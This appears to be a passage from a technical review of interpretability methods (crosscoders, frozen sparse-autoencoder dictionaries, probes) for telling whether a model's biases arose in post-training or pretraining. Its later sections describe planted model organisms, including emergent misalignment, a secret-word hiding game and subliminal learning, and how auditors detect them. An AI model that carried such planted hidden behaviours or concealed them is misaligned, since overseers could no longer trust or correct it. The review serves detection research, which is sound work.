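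The crosscoder leaves out much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than transferring its reconstruction did. Over the early tokens, the error was less than half as effective as the reconstruction. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations, so the remaining 12% must contain much that affects behaviour, possibly including a bias.

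Dumas and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference y − x. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the divergence over whole responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. This makes it useful for finding what changed. It is less suited to testing whether a concept existed before post-training, because the difference includes both concepts that are new to the chat model and old ones that have become active in new places.

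### Latents that fire on chat markers

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers of the chat format. These tokens also carry much of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the chat model as a hybrid using the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer.

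This complicates the comparison with the base model, which has rarely or never seen these markers. A latent that fires on them might represent something post-training created or reflect the base model's failure to process the format. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that these labels, along with the smaller dictionary, may explain why that crosscoder had so few chat-only latents. For a bias such as caving, researchers can run the models on plain text to check whether the latent still fires in the chat model and still has a low ratio.

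### A new concept or an old one in a new place

Even when it works as intended, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old concept that now activates in other contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is the most serious one for questions of origin.

The decoupling example shows why. In the solution with three latents, the chat-only latent fires on just the 20 tokens where the concept is active in the chat model but not in the base model. Latent scaling tests for the latent in the base activations only on those tokens, where it is absent, so ν = 0 and the latent counts as chat-specific. Yet the base model represents the same concept, along the same direction, on 120 other tokens, so the two models differ only in when the concept is active.

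Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each model, and those they could interpret fired in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. They suggest that post-training may slightly change the context in which a feature fires. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the tuned model has a similar feature that also depends on what the user asked. When they simulated features that were active in both models but rarely at the same time, the crosscoder represented them as latents specific to each model. The replication on Gemma, however, had many more chat-specific than base-specific latents.

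One way to check a chat-only latent is to look for a shared or base-only latent that points in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found no such match with a cosine similarity above 0.9 for any chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This is some evidence against simple reuse, but the threshold is strict. In most of Tsatsos's tests, fine-tuning rotated the direction for harmful requests so far that such a search would miss it.

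A chat-specific latent could reflect either a bias that post-training created or one that was already present and surfaced later. To tell which, researchers need to know where the feature fired in the base model. A fixed dictionary can track this because it keeps each feature's definition the same across checkpoints.

### The stereotype latent

One of the chat-specific latents in Gemma-2 2B responds to stereotypes about groups of people. It fired strongly on "Why are men so evil?" and on a message from a user who disliked French people. It did not fire on a question about building a bomb or on one about whether sex should hurt, although other refusal latents did.

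Minder and colleagues then steered the chat model with the latent while it answered "How do I make cheese?" The effect was clearest at five times the highest strength they had observed in ordinary text. The model first warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful, then discussed cheese. When they steered with a latent for dangerous requests instead, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, then offered some general information. The two latents therefore affect the reasons the model gives for refusing, at least when researchers activate them artificially.

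The chat-specific latent for stereotypes seems to help the model recognise prejudiced requests and object to them, so its existence does not show that post-training made the model biased. The latent would be part of a bias if, for example, it fired on insults against one nationality but not on identical insults against another, and the model refused only the first. Minder and colleagues did not run paired prompts of this kind.

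The latent also doesn't show that the concept of a stereotype is new to the chat model. Pretraining data contain many discussions of stereotypes, so the base model probably represents the concept somewhere. Only the chat model seems to have a signal of this kind on user requests and the markers that follow them.

A crosscoder comparison can also miss a bias that post-training introduced, because the bias may have no latent of its own. Suppose both models have one latent for the user's gender and another for the user's expertise. If post-training made the expertise latent fire more often when the gender latent does, the chat model would have acquired a biased association. Each latent's directions could still be equally long in the two models, which would give a Δ of about 0.5. To find the association, researchers would have to vary the user's gender in paired prompts and measure the strength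 of the expertise latent. The crosscoder computes a single strength from both models' activations, so a more direct measure is the dot product of each model's own activation with its direction for that latent.

### Designated shared features and dedicated features

Crosscoder latents specific to one model are often hard to interpret. In comparisons by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so it has twice the net benefit, which a model-specific latent can match only by combining several concepts and firing more often.

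They solved this by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent had to have the same direction in both models and received only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, which left more room for clear model-specific latents. When they compared a base model with a tuned version, most of the model-specific latents had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The best penalty depends on the models. Chaudhari and colleagues needed about 0.7 times the usual penalty for their two separately trained models.

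In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) introduced a stricter design, the dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents before training starts. Only A's latents and the shared ones can help rebuild A's activations, and likewise for B. In simulations where the researchers knew the true features, this crosscoder found more of the model-specific ones than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, because missing a feature is worse than checking a false lead. False positives are more damaging for questions of origin, because each is a shared feature that looks as if training had created it. The norm difference can't reveal them, since it is exactly 0 or 1 for every dedicated latent by design.

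The most relevant latents concern political slant. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, one latent specific to Qwen controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one specific to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering along either latent changed the behaviour of the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in only four. Most of the other model-specific latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

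Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these slants came from, and they could not have determined this by comparing tuned models from different developers. They also stress that "exclusive" refers to a representation, so Llama may well contain information about the party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they found pairs of mirrored features like those Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reported. The method may therefore be least reliable for comparing a model before and after post-training, which is the comparison needed here.

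*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder with dedicated features to compare a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a version trained by RL to call software tools. Steering the RL model with one of its dedicated features raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82), though the test used only 40 prompts.

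The dedicated latents contained only part of the ability. Passing the RL model's activations through the crosscoder also improved its tool choices, by an average of 34.8 points with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. The improvement fell to 25.8 points when the researchers penalised the dedicated latents. They conclude that some of the signal moved into the shared latents, and describe the dedicated part as a filter that concentrates the difference without isolating it.

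In the same study, the base model never chose the right tool on its own. When the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions of them, it named the right tool in 6.8% of cases on average, with no further training. The reconstructions had apparently added information from the RL model. Evidence that a base model already had a bias should therefore come from its original activations, not from a crosscoder's reconstructions of them.

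### Choosing the layer, width and data

A crosscoder covers only the layer it is trained on. Most of these studies chose a middle layer, where they expected the richest representations. But the patching experiments showed that a change can be visible at some layers and not others. Shportko and colleagues tried several layers and found no dedicated latents for tool use at two of them. To study a bias, it would be sensible to find the layers where patching changes the answer and train crosscoders there. This takes a moderate amount of compute for small models, since one crosscoder for Gemma-2 2B took about 10 hours to train on a single A100 GPU.

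The width, or number of latents, affects how finely a crosscoder divides concepts. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents in the replication's crosscoder, which had 16,384 latents, and 3,176 in their own L1 crosscoder, which was 4.5 times as wide. The two were also trained on different text, so width may explain only part of the difference in counts. In dedicated-feature crosscoders, the size of each partition also matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the broad party-alignment latent whether they reserved 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary for each model, but the smaller partitions missed some narrower latents, such as those about Taiwan or Hong Kong. The number of chat-only latents is therefore a poor measure of how much post-training changed a model. A latent that appears at several widths and in several training runs is much better evidence of a change.

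The training text limits what a crosscoder can find. Minder and colleagues used web pages and real chat logs, 100 million tokens of each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that removing the chat transcripts from their data reduced the number of model-specific latents by about 20%. A bias that appears only after a particular cue may be too rare in either kind of text for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it. Researchers studying caving could add many questions with and without a user's hint, and hold back a separate set for testing. The added text needs enough variety that a latent doesn't just detect the question format. Even this may not be enough when the whole fine-tuning was narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) changes the design for such cases.

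## Following base-model features through post-training with one fixed dictionary

To distinguish new concepts from existing ones that appear in new places, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and freeze it. They then use it to encode the activations of every later checkpoint, so any change in a latent's strength comes from the model rather than the dictionary.

### The procedure

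1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations at one layer, then freeze it.
2. Run the base model and each later checkpoint on identical tokens, and encode all the activations with the frozen dictionary.
3. Record how strongly and how often each latent fires, separately for each kind of prompt.
4. Rank the latents by how much they changed, and read the text on which the top ones fire.

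Let zᵢⱼ(t) be the strength of latent j on prompt i at checkpoint t, where 0 is the base model and T the final checkpoint. With N prompts, the measures are:

mean activation: aⱼ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ(t)

firing rate: rⱼ(t) = share of prompts with zᵢⱼ(t) > 0

drift: Δⱼ = aⱼ(T) − aⱼ(0)

Suppose the base model has a latent for one person deferring to another. Researchers test it on 50 fictional dialogues and 50 quiz questions that include a user's hint.

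| Prompts | Base model | Tuned model | Base mean | Tuned mean | Drift |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 dialogues | Fires on 20, strength 2 | Fires on 10, strength 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50 hinted questions | Never fires | Fires on 20, strength 1 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| All 100 | Fires on 20 | Fires on 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The overall drift is zero because the rise and the fall cancel. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which uses a frozen dictionary to study models fine-tuned on one task after another, avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute change on each prompt, which gives 0.4 here. But only the split by prompt type shows that the latent's activation has shifted from dialogues to hints. In this example, the model learned the concept in pretraining and came to link it to a user's hint in post-training.

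A crosscoder might have assigned the hinted questions a chat-only latent, which would make the concept look new. The fixed dictionary can show whether post-training strengthened an existing concept, weakened it or moved it to other contexts. Because the dictionary encodes each model separately, researchers can also compare how much a cue raises a latent in the base model and in the tuned model.

### Which activations to train the dictionary on

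Some fixed dictionaries don't come from the base model alone, but *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses one that does, with 256 latents, at every SFT checkpoint. It averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts before encoding them, so it can't show which prompts a latent responds to.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead trained one dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints. A pooled dictionary can include features that appear only during RL. But a latent's presence in it no longer shows that the concept existed before RL, so researchers have to check whether the latent fires in the starting model.

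Another option is to update the dictionary at each checkpoint. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this throughout the pretraining of several small models, starting each dictionary from the previous one. Some latents came to respond to different words or concepts, and their directions kept moving even after their meanings had settled. This method helps with studying how features form, but it makes it less clear what counts as the same latent across checkpoints. These changes also suggest that a dictionary from early in pretraining would be a poor reference for post-training.

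### Whether base dictionaries fit tuned models

Tracking only works if the base dictionary still describes the tuned model's activations reasonably well. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this by replacing a chat model's middle-layer activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measuring the loss, or next-token prediction error. They compared it with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

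loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with dictionary) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

For Mistral-7B Instruct, the base dictionary recovered (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%, and a dictionary trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. These scores are weak evidence of near-perfect transfer because replacing the whole activation with zeros does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeros are a very unrealistic comparison. The gap was larger in explained variance, at 60.9% for the base dictionary and 69.2% for the chat dictionary.

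These figures also exclude unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Including them lowered the base dictionary's explained variance to 32.2%. Fine-tuning the dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% achieved by a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

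Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary recovered only about 25% of the loss. Post-training had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. Transfer also failed on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning, its original dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than a vector of zeros would, according to *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). Researchers therefore need to check the dictionary's fit for each pair of checkpoints.

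*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions of six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. The dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. Reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse for chat text on the chat model than for web text on the base model. About 5 percentage points of this came from the change of text, which also affected the base model, and only 2 to 3 from the change of model. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models.

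The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining. If they are right, a good fit can partly reflect how much assistant-like text the base model was trained on.

They then looked at the web-text tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these, the overlap between the latents active in the base model and those active in the chat model was 0.1 to 0.5 (the number active in both divided by the number active in either). With 100 active latents per model, 18 to 67 were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts.

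There is good evidence that firing patterns changed, but the overlap probably exaggerates the change. The researchers selected the tokens that differed most, and the dictionary always keeps 100 latents, so a small shift can replace the weakest ones. The conclusion about existing concepts is less secure, because a dictionary of base features could hardly have shown anything else.

### What moved during reinforcement learning

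Du, Tang and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of RL on mathematics problems, with 13 checkpoints. Their main dictionary had 12,288 latents and covered layer 27 of 28. They measured drift at the last token of each prompt.

Only about ten latents changed substantially. Those that strengthened fired on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened fired on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. In separate dictionaries for other layers, the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so the change was concentrated near the output.

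To separate formatting from content, the researchers measured how often the model answered correctly in any format and how often it used the answer wrapper required for the reward. They also steered the starting model along the directions of the latents that RL had strengthened.

| Model | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper | Correct and in a wrapper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
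| After RL | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |
| Starting model, steered | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the measured gain came from formatting. Correct answers rose by about 3 percentage points, well within the uncertainty, while use of the wrapper rose by 44 points. Steering reproduced both results, which is good evidence that the strengthened latents affect the format. Content improved with longer training, and after a further 2,000 steps the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

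The direction of the main changes was fairly reproducible. Five of the most changed latents moved the same way in three RL runs with different data or algorithms. But across four algorithms, the average rank correlation between the drifts of all latents was only 0.42, so a latent's exact rank means little.

A larger concern is that the dictionary left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. That share barely changed during training, so the dictionary's fit didn't get much worse, but the content of the unexplained half could still have changed. The starting model had also already gone through post-training, so the study shows what RL changed in an assistant but not what the assistant inherited from pretraining. The paper describes a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features but reports no results from it.

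### What moved during supervised fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) took another instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B IT, and fine-tuned four copies of it, each on a different task. He encoded each copy's activations with Gemma Scope 2, a public set of dictionaries that he kept frozen.

The raw activations barely changed direction, but the latents changed much more. The results below are for layer 22 of 26, and a similarity of 1 means no change.

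| Training task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents | Latents classified | Structure | Code | Reasoning | Unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 | 10 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.968 | 0.708 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 | 10 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 | 50 | 14% | 26% | 18% | 12% |

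To find out which latents had changed, Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. He pushed the original activations along the most disruptive of these directions and noted which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted these latents into categories using short descriptions. The categories include "structure", for things like bullet points and JSON, and "unrelated", for trivia with no connection to the task.

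Chopra suggests that the code latents support structured text in general, since they changed even on tasks without code. If so, 40% to 60% of the classified latents concerned formatting. This agrees in direction with the RL study, but there are too few latents to estimate the share reliably. In two of the tasks, a single latent accounts for 10 percentage points.

The number of latents also depends on the method, which took the ten most affected ones for each disruptive direction. The 30 latents that switched at layer 7 therefore came from three directions, and the 10 at layer 22 came from one. Chopra concludes from this difference that safety training mainly changes early layers, but it is very weak evidence.

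The low similarity of the latents also needs a point of comparison, because a small shift can push many latents across their firing thresholds. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the same training with different random seeds to see how much change is normal. They used frozen dictionaries for two layers of Qwen3-1.7B and listed the 10,000 pairs of latents that fired together most strongly. The distance between two lists is the share of their combined pairs that appear in only one list.

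SFT moved the list by 0.057 to 0.061 from the starting model, while two SFT runs with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. SFT therefore had a real effect, but a comparison with a single run would have mixed it with a lot of chance variation. Changes from DPO were at the edge of the variation between runs, and changes from light RL were within it. A dictionary of random directions also detected the SFT change, so meaningful latents are needed to name a shift but not to detect it.

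Neither Chopra's study nor the RL study tested a bias, but they suggest that if researchers studying one rank all latents by drift, the ranking may consist mostly of latents related to formatting. Researchers can reduce this problem by ranking latents by how much their response to the cue changed.

### Why the method leans towards inheritance

A dictionary trained on the base model has no latent for a feature that post-training created. The encoder can only represent the feature with existing latents, and whatever they can't capture ends up in the reconstruction error. If the new direction partly overlaps with old ones, some existing latents will fire, and the new feature will look like drift in old features. A researcher who examines only the latents will therefore conclude that the feature was inherited from the base model, whether or not it was.

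Galichin and colleagues rebuilt the refusal direction from the 64 base latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat version of Gemma-2 2B. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original direction, so it accounts for only about 26% (0.51²) of that direction's squared length. The rest could come from other base latents or from something introduced in post-training.

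A good overall fit does not rule out a new feature. Suppose the squared length of a typical activation is 100 and the dictionary leaves an error of 30. Post-training adds a bias signal on 5% of tokens, with a squared length of 2, that the dictionary can't describe. The average error rises only from 30 to 30.1, but on the affected tokens it rises to 32. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Dictionaries with parts frozen at random values performed competitively with fully trained ones, although the trained ones explained more variance in all 30 comparisons.

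Several checks can reveal a missing feature:

- Compare the error on matched prompts. Measure how much the cue raises the reconstruction error in each model. A larger rise in the tuned model suggests that the dictionary is missing something related to the cue.
- Probe the error. Train one probe for the bias on the reconstructions and another on the errors. If the errors predict the bias well in the tuned model but not in the base model, the latents don't give the full picture.
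- Adapt a copy of the dictionary. Fine-tune it on the tuned model's activations, then look for latents whose directions resemble none of the old ones.
- Test the old latents' effect. Add only their changes to the base model's activations, and run the result through the tuned model's later layers. If the bias doesn't appear, something outside those changes matters.

The third check needs a control, because further training of any kind can make a dictionary outdated. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show how to build one. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B for five rounds on text that each model had generated itself, and trained matched copies for the same number of steps on real text. They then compared frozen dictionaries with fine-tuned ones:

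staleness = error of the frozen dictionary − error of the adapted dictionary

Subtracting the matched copy's staleness leaves the staleness due to the kind of training data. To study a bias, researchers could give the matched copy the same post-training but replace the examples suspected of causing the bias with neutral ones.

As the models trained on their own text, the frozen dictionaries fitted them progressively worse, especially in Gemma's later layers. Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of this gap. In Pythia, probes limited to the one, two or five most useful latents still did worse than in the matched copy, but probes on all the latents did about as well, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents. An adapted dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activations well even if a latent that once stood for a single concept no longer does.

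## Checking the answer on models whose training history is controlled

Nobody knows for certain where a released model's bias came from, so nobody can tell whether comparing the model's checkpoints gave the right answer. Before relying on a method, researchers should try it on models whose training history they control. They can make such a model, often called a model organism, by training it to have a particular behaviour. A method can fail by missing the behaviour, or by finding it but tracing it to the wrong phase of training. Most published tests check only for the first failure.

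### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 model organisms based on chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All had gone through narrow fine-tuning, or extra training on a single topic or task. The table also counts the models in *Delta-Crosscoder*, which used the same four kinds of model organism.

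| Kind | How researchers plant the behaviour | Minder and colleagues | *Delta-Crosscoder* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| False facts | Train on invented documents, for example about how to bake a cake | 20 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment | Train on bad advice in one area, after which the model also gives harmful answers elsewhere | 6 | 6 |
| Taboo word game | Train the model to hint at a secret word without revealing it | 6 | 1 |
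| Subliminal learning | Train on number sequences that give the model a liking for cats | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its starting model on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training topic. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations for each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over texts of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's activation at token j and hⱼ is the starting model's. To turn δ into words, they used Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever token δ represents. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ while it answered everyday requests.

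Depending on the model and the kind of behaviour, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the training topic. When the model trained to express a love of cats was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the general topic or behaviour.

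| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patchscope and steering results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Patchscope and steering results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that activation differences can reveal narrow fine-tuning. In a test with five false facts and two model families, the agent did about equally well when the comparison used the pretrained base model instead of the chat model. The difference then included the effects of all the ordinary post-training, but the narrow topic still stood out. A researcher comparing only the first and last checkpoints could therefore find a late, narrow change easily but miss a broader one.

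### Why narrow fine-tuning is an easy case

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same topic, so the model can predict the examples better by always representing that topic, even when the text is about something else.

To test whether the trace was overfitting, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the starting model. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents in all three model families. In two families it also made the model better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

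Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so part of the reduction in that model may be due to a weaker planted belief.

Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models, δ gave no clearer results than the baselines, apart from a few Chinese tokens of uncertain meaning in one model. Success on narrow model organisms may therefore greatly overstate how well a method would work on a bias introduced by ordinary post-training.

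*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether more realistic training makes a planted behaviour harder to find. The study built 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often. One method added examples of the quirk to OLMo 2's original DPO data, so the model learned it during normal post-training. The other six fine-tuned a finished model.

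A language model acting as an investigator tried to identify the quirks without knowing what they were. It used steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Quirks learned during the normal DPO stage were often among the hardest to find. But the ranking of the training methods by difficulty changed with the quirk, the model and the tool, and mixing in unrelated data made some quirks easier to find. Sparse autoencoders gave too little valid signal for the main results.

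The researchers also trained 96 models on answers written by the quirky models or by models instructed to show the quirk. The quirks in these 96 models were generally much harder still to find. Calibrating a method on one model organism is therefore not enough, even if that model shows the behaviour as strongly as the model of interest.

### Making a crosscoder look for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect by averaging activation differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues note in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders often miss it because they favour shared latents.

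Suppose the starting model's activation has a squared length of 100, and fine-tuning adds a vector at right angles to it with a squared length of 1. The squared lengths of the two models' activations then sum to 201. A latent that captures the added vector accounts for only 1/201, or about 0.5%, of the total squared length the crosscoder must reconstruct, even if that vector completely changes the model's answer.

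Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for the difference itself. With x as the starting model's activation and y as the fine-tuned model's, the added term is:

delta loss = ‖(y − x) − Σⱼ fⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)‖²

As before, fⱼ is a latent's strength, and pⱼ and qⱼ are its directions in the two models. The sum covers only the 80% of latents not designated as shared, so shared latents can't account for the difference. In the example, the latent that removed 0.5% of the original target removes all of this target.

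The training text also makes the difference larger. Both models answer prompts from a general collection, and the crosscoder then trains on each model's activations for both sets of answers. If fine-tuning changed how a model answers, the text will contain examples of the change.

For each model organism, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared latents that skewed most towards the fine-tuned model. They steered both models with these latents and read the texts that activated each one most strongly.

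| Planted behaviour | Effect of steering the fine-tuned model | Effect of steering the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Brought up the planted topic in answers to unrelated questions | Made the model accept the false claim |
| Emergent misalignment | One latent increased harmful answers, another increased refusals | Had the same two effects |
| Taboo word game | One latent made the model cautious, another made it speak in riddles | No result given |
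| Subliminal learning | Subtracting the latent removed the stated preference for cats | Increased talk of animals in general |

Using Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues found a latent that affected the planted behaviour in each of the ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. But Delta-Crosscoder's default training data included the text used to plant the behaviour. Researchers studying a released model may not have that text, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

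The check for false positives is weak. The method found no model-specific latents when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but identical models have no differences to misinterpret. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on neutral data and count the latents that seem to represent a new bias.

The false facts also show a problem with using steering to tell when a behaviour arose. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Steering it with the latent made it agree, although the claim came from documents that researchers had invented. Someone who didn't know the model's history could take this as evidence that the belief was already there. Kassem and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about emergent misalignment, describing it as an inactive capability of the starting model.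 They may be right, but the cake example shows that steering alone can't establish it.

### What a planted belief does to an old probe

Researchers can also train a known belief into a model to test how far to trust a probe from an earlier checkpoint. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on documents about an invented company and its AI model. This training instilled one of four behaviours, such as concern for animal welfare.

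Before this training, the researchers fitted a truth probe to the post-trained model using 1,600 unrelated factual statements. They froze the probe and applied it to statements saying that various people, companies, places and objects exist. Some of these were real, such as Marie Curie, some came from well-known fiction, and others were names the researchers made up. The training documents were not about any of them.

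The table gives averages over the four behaviours for Qwen3-14B. The last column shows results for grafting, the researchers' term for training the weight changes on the base model and then adding them to the post-trained model.

| Measure | Before | Documents trained into the post-trained model | Grafted from the base model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe's AUROC for real against fictional | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
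| Probe's score for real things | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Probe's score for made-up things | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| Model's own belief in real things | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Model's own belief in made-up things | 6% | 60% | 23% |

The probe became less accurate even for things unrelated to the planted belief, so when a probe transfers poorly, the cause may be general damage from fine-tuning rather than a change in the bias under study. The probe's results were also misleading. The model's answers showed much more belief in made-up things and about the same belief in real ones, while the probe mainly showed less belief in real things.

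Training the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B directly on the documents lowered the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.82. But the gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things fell from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. The ranking changed little, but a fixed threshold would have become much less reliable.

These results concern probes transferred from a post-trained model to a later version of it, not from a base model to a chat model. They still support the earlier advice to also train a new probe on the later checkpoint.

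### Swapping the instruction data

Another way to control a model's history is to give different base models the same post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each model separately on its usual instruction data and on the other model's, a procedure they call cross-tuning. Three random seeds for each combination gave 12 models.

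Researchers tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after a question mentions a high number. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing the model's answers to prompts with and without the biasing element. If a model's biases came mainly from its instruction data, models trained on that data should have similar scores. If they came mainly from the base model, models that share a base model should have similar scores.

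The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits by comparing each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, average score per bias | Silhouette, individual scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available, fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B, so it isn't limited to the lighter LoRA training used in the main experiment.

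The effect is modest, however. Models with different base models were only about 12% further apart on average than models with the same one (1.327 against 1.183). For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. These results suggest that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but they don't show that most of a tuned model's bias is inherited.

The base models differed in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that the data caused the difference.

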